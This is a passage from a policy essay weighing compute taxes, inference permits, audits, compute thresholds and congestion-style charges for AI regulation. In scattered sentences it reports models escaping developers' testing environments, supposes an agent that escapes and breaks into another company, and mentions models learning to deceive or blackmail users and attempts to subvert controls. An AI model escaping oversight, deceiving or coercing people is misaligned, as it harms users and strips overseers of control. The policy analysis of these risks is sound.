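Bornstein and Bedi prefer a permit scheme, in which a government would give each large AI company free allowances every year for the power it uses in inference. Companies could sell unused allowances to one another or save them for later years. Those that used more power than their allowances covered would pay a heavy penalty. The scheme leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would damage advanced research. The scheme aims to lower emissions and to help small, efficient companies, which could earn money by selling allowances to less efficient rivals.

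Free allowances still give a company a reason to use less. Every operation uses up part of an allowance that the company could have sold, so the market price of allowances is a cost even to a company that never buys any. Bornstein and Bedi show this with a simple model. A company chooses its number of operations, x, to make the following as large as possible:

−x^(−k) − ax

The first term represents the errors the company's AI makes, which shrink as it uses more operations, and k determines how fast. The second is the cost of computing, where each operation costs a. The company minimizes the total by using x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. If each operation also requires a permit with a market price of b, the best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. With k = 1 and a permit price equal to the cost of computing, the company uses 29 percent fewer operations.

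Under the scheme, a company's free allowances grow with the number of operations it performs, but the calculation treats them as fixed. Bornstein and Bedi would multiply a company's operations by a benchmark for the power each operation should take, then adjust the result for individual companies. If the benchmark is 10 units of power per operation and a company needs only 8, it receives enough allowances for 25 percent more operations than it performed. If it doubles its operations, its allowances eventually double too. The company therefore has a strong incentive to use less power per operation, but a much weaker one to perform fewer operations.

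The scheme is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap on use. That may suit a government that cares about electricity per query, but total consumption could still rise as the industry grows. Despite its name, the scheme also has a threshold, because only companies above a prescribed number of FLOP have to take part.

### Reports and audits that grow with use

Duties that involve no payment can also grow with use. As a company's computing increases, a regulator could require monthly reports instead of yearly ones, or more hours of auditing. Suppose the rule were one hour of auditing for every 10^23 FLOP of inference. The hypothetical developer, which performs 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, would need 8,000 hours of auditing a year, or four or five auditors working full time. If demand grew tenfold, it would need 80,000 hours.

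Scaling oversight hours with use makes more sense for some tasks than others. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes about the same time whether it has a thousand users or a billion. But ten times the use produces ten times the records to sample and probably more incidents to investigate.

The main current example is in California. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts. The recommendations include a power to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing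 AI research, and that the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a similar measure in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which lists 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. One is how a company divides its computing among different activities. They think companies could record this fairly easily, and want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside research groups could make rougher estimates from public information.

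A hypothetical company that ran 100,000 chips all quarter might report about 218 million chip-hours: 120 million serving customers, 50 million training new models, 20 million on experiments designed by its staff, and 28 million on experiments that AI agents designed and ran. AI doing AI research would account for 13 percent of the total. The company could take these figures from its job-scheduling software, as long as someone had labelled each job by purpose.

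A company of any size can calculate this measure, so it needs no compute cut-off. A firm with 1,000 chips and the same division of work would report the same 13 percent, and nothing changes when a model passes 10^26 FLOP. The report also covers work that a training threshold misses, since agents can carry out research for months without anybody training a new frontier model.

However, a share alone is a poor measure of scale. Thirteen percent of 100,000 chips is a much larger research effort than 13 percent of 1,000, so a regulator would also want the total. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the Californian recommendation as disclosure of how much computing developers use to automate AI development, which would provide that total.

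The cap is itself a threshold, but on a share of compute rather than an amount. It would affect companies unevenly. Under a cap of 13 percent, a company could double its automated research by doubling its chips, provided it found other uses for most of the new ones. A tiny laboratory with no customers might devote nearly all its compute to research and so exceed the cap. The legislature could exempt small laboratories, but that would bring back a threshold in the amount of compute. Current Californian law may bring one back anyway, because if the legislature simply added the quarterly report to the duties of large frontier developers, the existing compute and revenue tests would decide who had to file it.

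Chan and colleagues warn against relying on any single measure. Agents that become better at choosing experiments might need fewer chips, so the reported share would fall even as they took over more of the work. The share also includes research that makes AI safer. Chan and colleagues would therefore also track how much of a company's research budget goes to equipment instead of staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' controls, among other measures.

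Some supporters want to treat reporting separately from restrictions. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, call for more transparency about automated research now. If slowing down became necessary, they would first define the level of automation at which severe risks are likely. The government would then give any company that passed this level incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, which is a reason to start by collecting information. A threshold based on automation would also be more closely tied to the danger they have in mind than one based on training compute.

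None of California's recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and a law it passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin considers that far too late, because he thinks AI systems might be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by next summer. The state could act sooner through an urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses, or through a special session. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think it very possible that early in 2027 the legislature will pass the cap or something like it, such as a limit on the percentage of compute used for all research and development. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations from January, but Wiblin notes that Becerra left out the cap when he listed the parts he welcomed.

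Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth, so a rule that scaled auditing hours with use would soon require more evaluators than exist. Letting companies choose their auditors is another problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The recommendations suggest that the state might assign auditors itself.

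They also propose a small surcharge on the fees that companies pay their auditors, so the payment would grow with oversight. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. The state would have to set the number of auditing hours, because the surcharge would encourage companies to buy fewer if they could choose.

### The economic objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes any tax on AI computing. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* notes that American output per hour often grew by more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s, while official projections put growth at 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF expects AI to close part of that gap. It argues that a tax would slow AI adoption, especially by small firms, raise costs in drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and drive investment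 to other countries.

Irwin and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Their token tax would exempt business uses, which make up most of ITIF's examples, and would not start until AI had begun to transform the economy. Taxes on electricity or on computing in general have no such exemption, so the objection applies fully to them. Bornstein and Bedi argue that a modest cost can even help an industry by making it more efficient. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that developed cheaper ways to train and run models after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. One company's success is weak evidence for this claim, because it does not show how much better China's developers would have done with more chips.

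ITIF also doubts that governments need the money. Labour's share of American income is about 57 percent, and ITIF calculates that it would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years the share has declined by about 0.1 percent a year. This is a good reason to doubt that a revenue crisis has begun, but it is weaker evidence about the future Irwin and colleagues fear, in which AI does most work, because nothing in those 73 years could replace human labour so broadly. Revenue could also keep growing and still fall behind the cost of supporting people who had lost their jobs.

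The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues from tax theory in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He distinguishes a tax on the stock of computing equipment, such as chips and data centres, from a tax on the flow of services it produces, and mostly criticises the first. Computing is an input to other products, and a well-known result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should avoid taxing inputs. Such a tax makes production less efficient, which leaves less to redistribute. Albrecht quotes Korinek and Lockwood, who liken a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution."

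He then asks who would bear the cost of a tax on capital. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so they would build fewer data centres until the remaining ones earned enough to cover the tax. The owners would end up with much the same return as before. Workers, whom the tax's supporters want to help, would have less equipment, produce less, and earn lower wages.

The last step depends on whether AI makes workers more productive or replaces them. In simple economic models, more equipment always raises wages, but in models where machines take over particular tasks, it can lower wages, at least for the people who used to do those tasks. Supporters of a tax on automation are mostly thinking of AI that replaces workers. Even if AI does replace them, the tax would raise prices for everybody, including the workers it protected.

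Albrecht suggests that the best tax rate might be negative, meaning a subsidy. A company that uses more chips helps manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, and later buyers benefit without paying for it. Computing also makes possible inventions in other industries that its suppliers never profit from. But he notes that the chip designer Nvidia may already capture most of the gains from learning, and says he distrusts arguments from externalities in general because people can use them to justify almost anything. He concludes that the case for a tax is not obvious, which is a weaker claim than his heading, "The optimal rate is below zero".

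Supporters can accept much of this, but the rule against taxing inputs assumes that the inputs do no harm to outsiders. Few economists would reject a tax on coal's pollution just because coal is an input to steel. Faivre and Cen add that passing the cost on to customers may be part of the purpose, since higher prices reduce the harmful activity. These replies depend on showing that computing does harm that nobody pays for, so they cannot justify a charge designed only to raise revenue.

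Albrecht's position is also closer to that of Irwin and colleagues than the titles of their work suggest. Both draw on Korinek and Lockwood, and both want to avoid taxing business inputs. Albrecht says that a tax on AI services that exempts businesses is an ordinary sales tax, and would rather tax all consumption at the same rate. Their remaining disagreement is over whether AI needs its own tax.

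The strength of the revenue objection depends on what the money is for. Korinek has said a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money", and Albrecht argues it could not fund a universal basic income without enormous rates. The economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so tripling the rate makes the loss nine times as large.

The same rule is a reason to prefer small charges with modest purposes. Faivre and Cen report that Congress allowed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing, up to $10 million for 2026. The hypothetical developer alone could cover that with a charge of $125,000 per 10^25 FLOP of inference, or one cent per million tokens. This is an eighth of the $1 million rate in the earlier example, so the economic loss would be about a sixty-fourth as large.

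### Ordinary use and dangerous training

Charges on use fall mostly on people who do no harm. At $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, a conversation of 10,000 tokens with the hypothetical developer's model would cost less than a tenth of a cent extra. The charge would be the same whether the user wanted help with homework or with a biological weapon. It would be too small to deter someone seeking a weapon, and raising it enough to deter them would make the model too expensive for homework help.

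A developer could train a dangerous model, keep it on its own computers, and owe nothing under a token tax. The permit scheme also leaves out training. A charge on every FLOP would cover training, but the hypothetical developer would make a single payment of only $3.6 million for a run that cost about $25 million in computing, at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. A company prepared to spend $25 million would probably spend $29 million. A rate high enough to double the cost of the run would add $560 million a year to the cost of serving the model to customers.

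A government could set a separate rate for training that rises with the size of the run. This would put more of the burden on developers of the largest models without affecting ordinary users much. But computing would no longer have a single price, and justifying the higher rates would require some of the same evidence as justifying thresholds, namely that larger training runs are more dangerous.

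Faivre and Cen accept that different harms call for charges at different points. Where harm grows with use, as with electricity, they would put the charge close to the customer. Where a model's existence causes irreversible harm, they would act earlier, during development. For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, while conceding that this would not distinguish good uses from bad. It would also miss a laboratory that had built something dangerous but not yet made money. They present taxes as an addition to safety rules, not a replacement, and they doubt that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, should have a price at all.

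The quarterly reports proposed in California avoid part of this problem, because they cover training and internal research without charging customers anything. If a company moved half its chips to research run by AI agents, the state would learn of it within about three months, even if the company released no new model. The state could not tell from the amount of computing whether the research was dangerous, so it would still have to find that out another way.

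## The case that training compute measures capability and not harm

More training compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model makes more kinds of harm possible. Whether any of that harm happens depends on who uses the model, what they use it for, how well its safeguards work and how many people it reaches. A regulator who knows only the training compute has to guess at these factors.

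For deliberate misuse, a simple product describes the later steps:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance that the model can help × chance that the safeguards fail × damage per success

Suppose two developers each train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Every year 1,000 people try to use each model for fraud, each model can help with half of the attempts, and a successful fraud costs its victim $10,000. One developer runs its model on its own servers and blocks 99 percent of these requests, so five frauds succeed and victims lose $50,000. The other publishes its model's parameters and users remove the safeguards, so 500 frauds succeed and victims lose $5 million. Both developers would have the same duties under a compute threshold and would pay the same charge on training compute.

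Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They name three influences on risk outside the model: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people have the means and the wish to do harm, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in, or help the software's owner fix them first. Even the effect of capability on accidents is unclear. People rely more on capable models, but these models also make fewer mistakes and are harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

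Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a model can do damage even when its developer uses it only internally, and that the danger depends partly on the company's security and management. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' testing environments.

### Hooker on compute and risk

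In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers and added that thresholds could draw safety staff away from existing risks.

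Hooker argues in part that compute doesn't determine capability, because better data, training methods and designs let developers get more from the same compute. She notes that Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares the models' sizes and not their training compute. Her stronger point is that scaling laws forecast a model's loss fairly well, but not when a particular dangerous ability will appear. A legislator choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 needs to know when such abilities will appear.

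She also objects that developers can improve a model without training it further, for example by letting it work longer on each answer. Heim and Koessler accept an estimate that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. They replied in 2024 that such improvements would rarely let a model overtake others trained with vastly more compute, since the larger models benefit too. OpenAI's o1 models, released that September, made this reply less convincing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when capability came mainly from huge training runs, regulators could track chips and electricity to see who was advancing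 and could roughly predict the result, but that they lose this ability as progress comes from other methods. Fine-tuning also takes very little compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so a large change in what a model does may barely alter its total compute.

The rest of Hooker's argument would hold even if compute predicted capability perfectly. Two models trained with the same amount of compute pose very different risks if only one is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Many products also combine several models, none of which may be large or dangerous alone. Adding languages to a model takes more compute, so a threshold can penalise a developer for serving more of the world's population.

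Biology was an early test case for Hooker's argument. xTrimoPGLM used about six times the training compute set by Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, but it did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Galactica, a science model with biological abilities, probably did not count as a biological model because most of its training data was not biological.

### Newsom's veto

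SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed, the attorney general could have sued them for damages.

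Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

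The first objection is a reason to add rules for small models, but it does not show that large ones need none. Newsom offered no example of a dangerous small model, writing only that such models "may emerge". The second objection is stronger for harms like unfair hiring, which depend on the setting, than for the mass-casualty harms that SB 1047 addressed, because a terrorist would not register a deployment as high-risk. Zvi argues similarly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers build unsafe systems first and the state then restricts what people may do with them, nobody can enforce the restrictions on the users, let alone on the systems.

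Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but mostly requires companies to publish and report information. His objection to a compute threshold therefore seems to have depended on the requirements it triggered.

### Ball on notification and costly rules

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, published *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in April 2024. It compares AI companies with banks. American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, and banks generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, so AI companies already want to use less of it for the same result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

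Ball concludes that a regulator has two poor options. Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models would exempt smaller developers, who soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Leaving it at 10^26 would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight as compute prices fall. He would still accept a reporting requirement at the compute levels of the most advanced models. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he says thresholds are fine for making sure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the federal government, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

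Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds only to trigger light duties, for much the same reason. In the earlier example, a threshold flagged 12 harmless models. Requiring a $10,000 notification for each would waste $120,000, while a $5 million licensing process would waste $60 million. Unlike Ball, who wanted voluntary standards for testing, Heim and Koessler consider testing light enough to require at a threshold.

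### Objections that also apply to a charge

Someone persuaded by these critics might want to replace the threshold with a charge per FLOP, which would answer only some of their objections.

| Objection to a training-compute threshold | Does it also count against a charge per FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number (Hooker) | No, although somebody has to justify the rate |
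| Falling prices bring small developers above the line (Ball) | Mostly no, because a small developer pays a small charge |
| Better methods produce the same capability with less compute (Hooker, Ball) | Yes. The charge falls while the danger stays the same |
| Models gain ability from computing done after training (Hooker) | Yes for a charge on training. A charge on all computing would at least rise with this use |
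| Safety training hardly changes the compute figure (Hooker) | Yes. The safer model even pays slightly more, for the extra training |
| A small, specialised model may be dangerous (Newsom) | Yes. Its developer would pay almost nothing |
| Harm depends on the setting and the use (Newsom) | Yes for misuse, but not for strain on the electricity grid |

Some objections apply only to thresholds, because they concern where to draw the line and whom it catches. Others are objections to using compute as a measure of danger, and these defeat a charge on compute as well as a threshold. Neither kind applies to a charge meant to pay for electricity or water, because that charge does not depend on what the model can do.

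### Triggers based on companies

Ball and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

The main argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A rival state might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each below every threshold. It might also own a powerful agent without secret biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, which could be dangerous in combination. A rule about the company can cover all of these cases. The regulator also doesn't have to decide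 when a modified model counts as new, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it trains or runs.

A spending test also avoids difficult accounting. If models begin to learn continuously while customers use them, training compute might come to include all the compute used to run them, and the total would be a poor measure of capability. A company might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count, a question their rule would not need to settle as long as the company kept spending.

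Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of general company-level tests such as staff numbers. These could miss a small company like DeepSeek, which built influential models, and catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending would exclude the huge firm, but it could still miss a lean developer that copied other companies' methods and built a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. Companies could also split their spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law, especially since so few companies are at the frontier.

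They worry more about a future in which many firms well behind the leaders can build models that help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. Their trigger is still a threshold on an input, and $1 billion of spending is no more direct evidence that anyone will come to harm than 10^26 FLOP is.

Another company-based approach would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that regulates an industry's members. Wall Street has had one for years, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is actively considering one for AI, with rules that would have the force of law for all frontier developers. This approach would still require a definition of a frontier developer.

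### Triggers based on capability

A capability test measures something closer to harm than training compute does. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, and keep updating the definition. That definition would cover the small, specialised models that worried Newsom, but only if someone tested them.

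Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would have a reason not to test for dangerous abilities if finding one brought heavy regulation, and the public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks. A legislature could avoid this by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another trigger, based on compute, spending or something else, to decide which companies must run them.

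Companies can also dispute a capability standard more easily than a number, especially if the government does not publish the standard. GPT-5.6 was not an isolated case, as the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria", according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by ARI, an advocacy group that favours federal regulation. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI as any system whose performance on general tests is within a year of the best, but concede that cruder measures are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Their definition would also miss a narrow system that was dangerous in one field but did badly on general tests.

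Hooker proposes a compromise in which regulators would combine compute and tests for specific risks into an index, rank the year's models by it, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The European Union's poverty line is also relative, set at 60 percent of median income so that it moves with wages. A relative threshold would give regulators a steady supply of models to examine and learn from.

A ranking has problems of its own. In a year with 1,000 models, a rule that selects the top 5 percent would select 50, whether none were dangerous or 200 were. If developers released another 1,000 trivial variants of small models, it would select 100, though no model had become more dangerous. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would rank high enough, so the rule would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive as a trigger.

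### Counting users and regulating uses

The number of users measures how widely a model is used, which training compute does not. This measure suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, where ten times as many users probably means about ten times as many victims. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to identify the most widely used models as well as the most capable. But the number of users is known only after release, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the developer of an open model may never know it. A model used only inside its developer has no customers, so this measure would not have captured the escapes that the Cato Institute mentions.

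Rules on particular uses target harm most directly. A rule on lending decisions applies to a bank that lets AI decide on loans, but not to someone who uses the same model to plan a holiday. However, the uses to cover are hard to define. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Limiting the definition to final decisions would remove most of that burden.

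Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and its users have little chance of noticing. Regulating users makes no sense if the danger is that a model will blackmail them.

Use-based rules are also hard to enforce when companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that worked this way and led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is breaking the rule or exempt from it.

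### Acting before the harm is visible

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that harm comes too late to trigger prevention. They are plainly right about rare catastrophes, for which a crude measure available before training is more useful than an accurate one available only after the disaster. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a regulator who waits for one has an 82 percent chance of seeing none in ten years, and would learn almost nothing from that. Estimating the risk in advance is not much easier. Heim and Koessler consider risk estimates the ideal basis for regulation in principle, but there is little history to draw on and a huge number of possible scenarios, so experts have to rely on judgement and may miss the scenario that matters.

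The reply fails for harms that are frequent and easy to observe. Suppose AI systems wrongly refuse 10,000 loans a year, or about 830 a month. If that number rose by a fifth, there would be about 170 more wrongful refusals a month, while monthly totals typically vary by chance by only about 30. A regulator with good records would notice the rise within a month or two and could act against the lenders responsible, without having to guess at the harm from training compute.

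Defenders also say that the alternatives are more expensive to measure or easier to dispute. This is true of capability tests and risk estimates, but much less true of research spending, since companies already keep accounts. Lawyers could still argue over which projects count. The sample law in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad, human-like abilities, and a company whose research spending is near $1 billion would have good reason to describe its projects more modestly.

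Near misses fall between the loan refusals and the catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system that is compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, like those for aircraft and vaccines. Such systems can collect near misses as well as injuries, so they can give some warning even of rare disasters. More severe incidents can also require more paperwork, so the burden depends on harm instead of compute. But companies may underreport, as has happened with vaccine reactions even where reporting was mandatory.

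Under current state laws, whether a developer has to report still depends on compute. If the hypothetical developer's agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California, because its model is below the compute threshold.

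## When harm calls for a flat rate, a rising rate or a cut-off

A flat rate suits harm that grows evenly with computing use, a rising rate suits harm that grows faster as a shared resource fills up, and a cut-off suits harm that jumps when a single training run passes a certain size. The cost of applying the rule can also justify a cut-off, even if the harm never jumps. All of this assumes a known figure for the harm, which is often the hardest thing to find in practice.

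### Harm that is the same for every unit

Suppose every 10^25 FLOP of inference causes $2 million of pollution damage, no matter who performs it or how much other computing takes place. The marginal external cost is then always $2 million per 10^25 FLOP, and the right charge is the same.

The charge makes a developer count damage that it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the first 10^25 FLOP are worth nearly $10 million to a developer and each further batch of 10^25 is worth less, until at 10^26 FLOP more computing is worth nothing. Without a charge, the developer uses the full 10^26. If each batch carries a $2 million charge, the developer stops at 8 × 10^25, because the next batch would be worth just under $2 million. The computing it gives up would have been worth $2 million in total and done $4 million of damage, so society is $2 million better off.

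A threshold does worse when every operation pollutes equally. If every developer above 10^25 FLOP owed a fixed $5 million, a developer that would lose about $40 million of value by staying below the line would pay the fee and still use 10^26 FLOP, so the fee would prevent no damage. A developer below the line would pay nothing for its pollution.

In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) reaches the same result in a model where firms differ in efficiency and the government cannot tell which are efficient. The best flat tax on output equals the harm per unit. The government needs to know the harm but not each firm's costs, because each firm compares the tax with its own costs. But a tax on output gives a firm no reason to make each unit less harmful. A charge per FLOP has the same weakness, which makes it less precise than a carbon tax.

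### Harm that rises with everybody's use

Another car delays nobody on an empty road, but on a nearly full one it slows down every driver behind it. Economists developed the theory of congestion pricing for this case, where the harm from one more user depends on how many others are already there.

If X drivers use a road and each trip takes t(X) minutes, their total travel time is X × t(X). One more driver raises the total by

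t(X) + X × t′(X)

where t′(X) is the extra time that the new driver adds to each trip. The new driver spends t(X) on the road and takes that into account when deciding whether to go. The other drivers bear X × t′(X), so the right charge is the value of that time.

A standard formula in road planning is

travel time = t0 × (1 + 0.15 × (v/c)^4)

where t0 is the time the trip takes on an empty road, v is the traffic and c is the road's capacity. One more vehicle adds 0.6 × t0 × v^3/c^4 to each trip. Multiplying by the number of vehicles, v, gives

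delay imposed on others = 0.6 × t0 × (v/c)^4

The table applies this to a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road, with drivers' time worth $15 an hour.

| Traffic as a share of capacity | Driver's own trip | Delay imposed on others, as a multiple of t0 | The same delay in minutes | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.2 minutes | 0.04 | 0.75 | $0.19 |
| 100% | 23 minutes | 0.6 | 12 | $3.00 |
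| 120% | 26.2 minutes | 1.24 | 24.9 | $6.22 |

Traffic grows by a fifth between the last two rows, but the charge doubles. At any level of traffic, the total delay a driver causes others is four times the delay that driver experiences. Some drivers stay away once they have to pay, so the charge should be based on the traffic that remains. A road that was at 120 percent of capacity might settle at 105 percent, with a charge of $3.65.

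The charge per vehicle rises with total traffic, but at any given moment it is the same for every driver, no matter who owns the vehicle or how many others they own. If AI computing strained a local power grid in the same way, an operation run at the busiest hour would do as much harm whether a start-up or a giant company ran it. A thousand small firms could together overload the grid while each stayed below a per-firm threshold.

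When the harm is congestion, the rate should depend on the total load on the grid, not on each firm's own use. A firm would pay the same rate as its neighbours in any given hour, but that rate might be high on a hot afternoon when the grid is nearly full and almost nothing at three in the morning.

### Large users that delay themselves

The road formula assumes that each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. But an airline may operate most of the flights at an airport, so adding one at a busy time delays its own other flights. *Airport congestion when carriers have market power* (Brueckner, 2002) showed that this changes the right charge. An airline with an airport to itself already bears all the delay it causes, so congestion gives no reason to charge it. Where several large airlines compete, each considers only the delay to its own flights.

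The charge should cover only the part that an airline ignores. In Brueckner (2002), in *Internalization of Airport Congestion*, which extends the argument to a network with two hub airports, the rule is

charge per flight = delay cost of one more flight × (1 − the airline's share of flights)

At an airport with four equal airlines, each would pay three-quarters of the delay cost its flights cause. Access Magazine's *Airport Congestion Management* works out the charges for Atlanta, where Delta operated about 70 percent of flights and AirTran about 10 percent. Delta would pay 30 percent of the delay cost its flights cause, and AirTran would pay 90 percent.

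Suppose one more flight causes $1,000 of delay and the airport handles 100 flights in the busy period. Delta would pay $300 for each of its 70 flights, or $21,000, while AirTran would pay $900 for each of its 10, or $9,000. Delta flies seven times as much as AirTran but would pay only a little over twice as much. If Delta paid the full $1,000 for each flight, it would bear 70 percent of the delay cost twice, once through its own late flights and again through the charge.

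Among the 25 most congested American airports, those with fewer and larger airlines had fewer delays, other things equal. Brueckner treats this as evidence that airlines take their own delays into account, but he calls it rudimentary, and other studies contradict it. The economist Joseph Daniel argues that when a large airline cuts its flights, small rivals fill the gaps, so the large airline gains nothing from the cut. If so, every airline should pay the full delay cost.

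Brueckner also warns that a congestion charge can do harm. A powerful airline may already schedule too few flights at busy times, because it would have to cut fares to fill more of them. The charge would then reduce the number of flights further.

An AI company would get the same discount only for harm it causes itself. A developer that overloads its own data centre slows its own work, so it needs no charge for that. But if its electricity use raises the risk of blackouts for a whole city, it bears only its own losses from a blackout, however large its share of AI computing. Where the discount applies, the largest user pays the lowest rate per unit, which is roughly the opposite of what happens under a threshold.

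An airport can avoid setting a different charge for each airline by fixing the number of take-off and landing slots and letting airlines trade them. No airline's decision then changes total congestion, so one market price is enough for all of them. Access Magazine notes that four American airports already used this system. Slots usually cover half an hour, though, which is too coarse if, as Daniel thinks, moving flights by as little as ten minutes can greatly reduce delays.

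### Charges and limits when costs are uncertain

Fixing the number of slots limits the total, whereas a threshold trigger lets the total grow. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when a limit does better than a charge. A regulator that knows everything can reach the same result with either. The limit and the charge lead to different results when the regulator has to commit before it knows how much it would cost firms to cut back.

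Suppose the regulator thinks developers should use 10 units of computing. It expects another unit to be worth $10 million to them at that level, with the value falling by $1 million for each additional unit. But its estimate is equally likely to be $4 million too high or $4 million too low. It can charge $10 million per unit or limit developers to 10 units. Under the charge, developers use 14 units if computing is worth more than expected and 6 if it is worth less, while under the limit they use 10 in both cases.

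The table shows society's average loss compared with what a regulator could achieve if it knew the true value.

| Harm from one more unit | Loss under the charge | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $10m | 0 | $8m |
| $10m at ten units, rising by $2m with each further unit | $10.7m | $2.7m |

Developers facing the charge respond to the true value of computing, so they always choose the right amount when every unit does the same harm. If each additional unit does more harm than the last, responding in the same way leads them to use 14 units, where another unit does $18 million of harm but costs them only $10 million.

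Restated for computing, Weitzman's formula is

advantage of the charge = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here b is how fast the harm from each further unit rises, c is how fast its value to developers falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error (16 in the example). With c = 1, the formula gives an advantage of $8 million when b is 0 and a disadvantage of $8 million when b is 2, which matches the table. A charge is better when the harm from each unit is nearly constant, and a limit is better when it rises steeply. Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes, where offering a price and waiting to see how many arrive could be disastrous.

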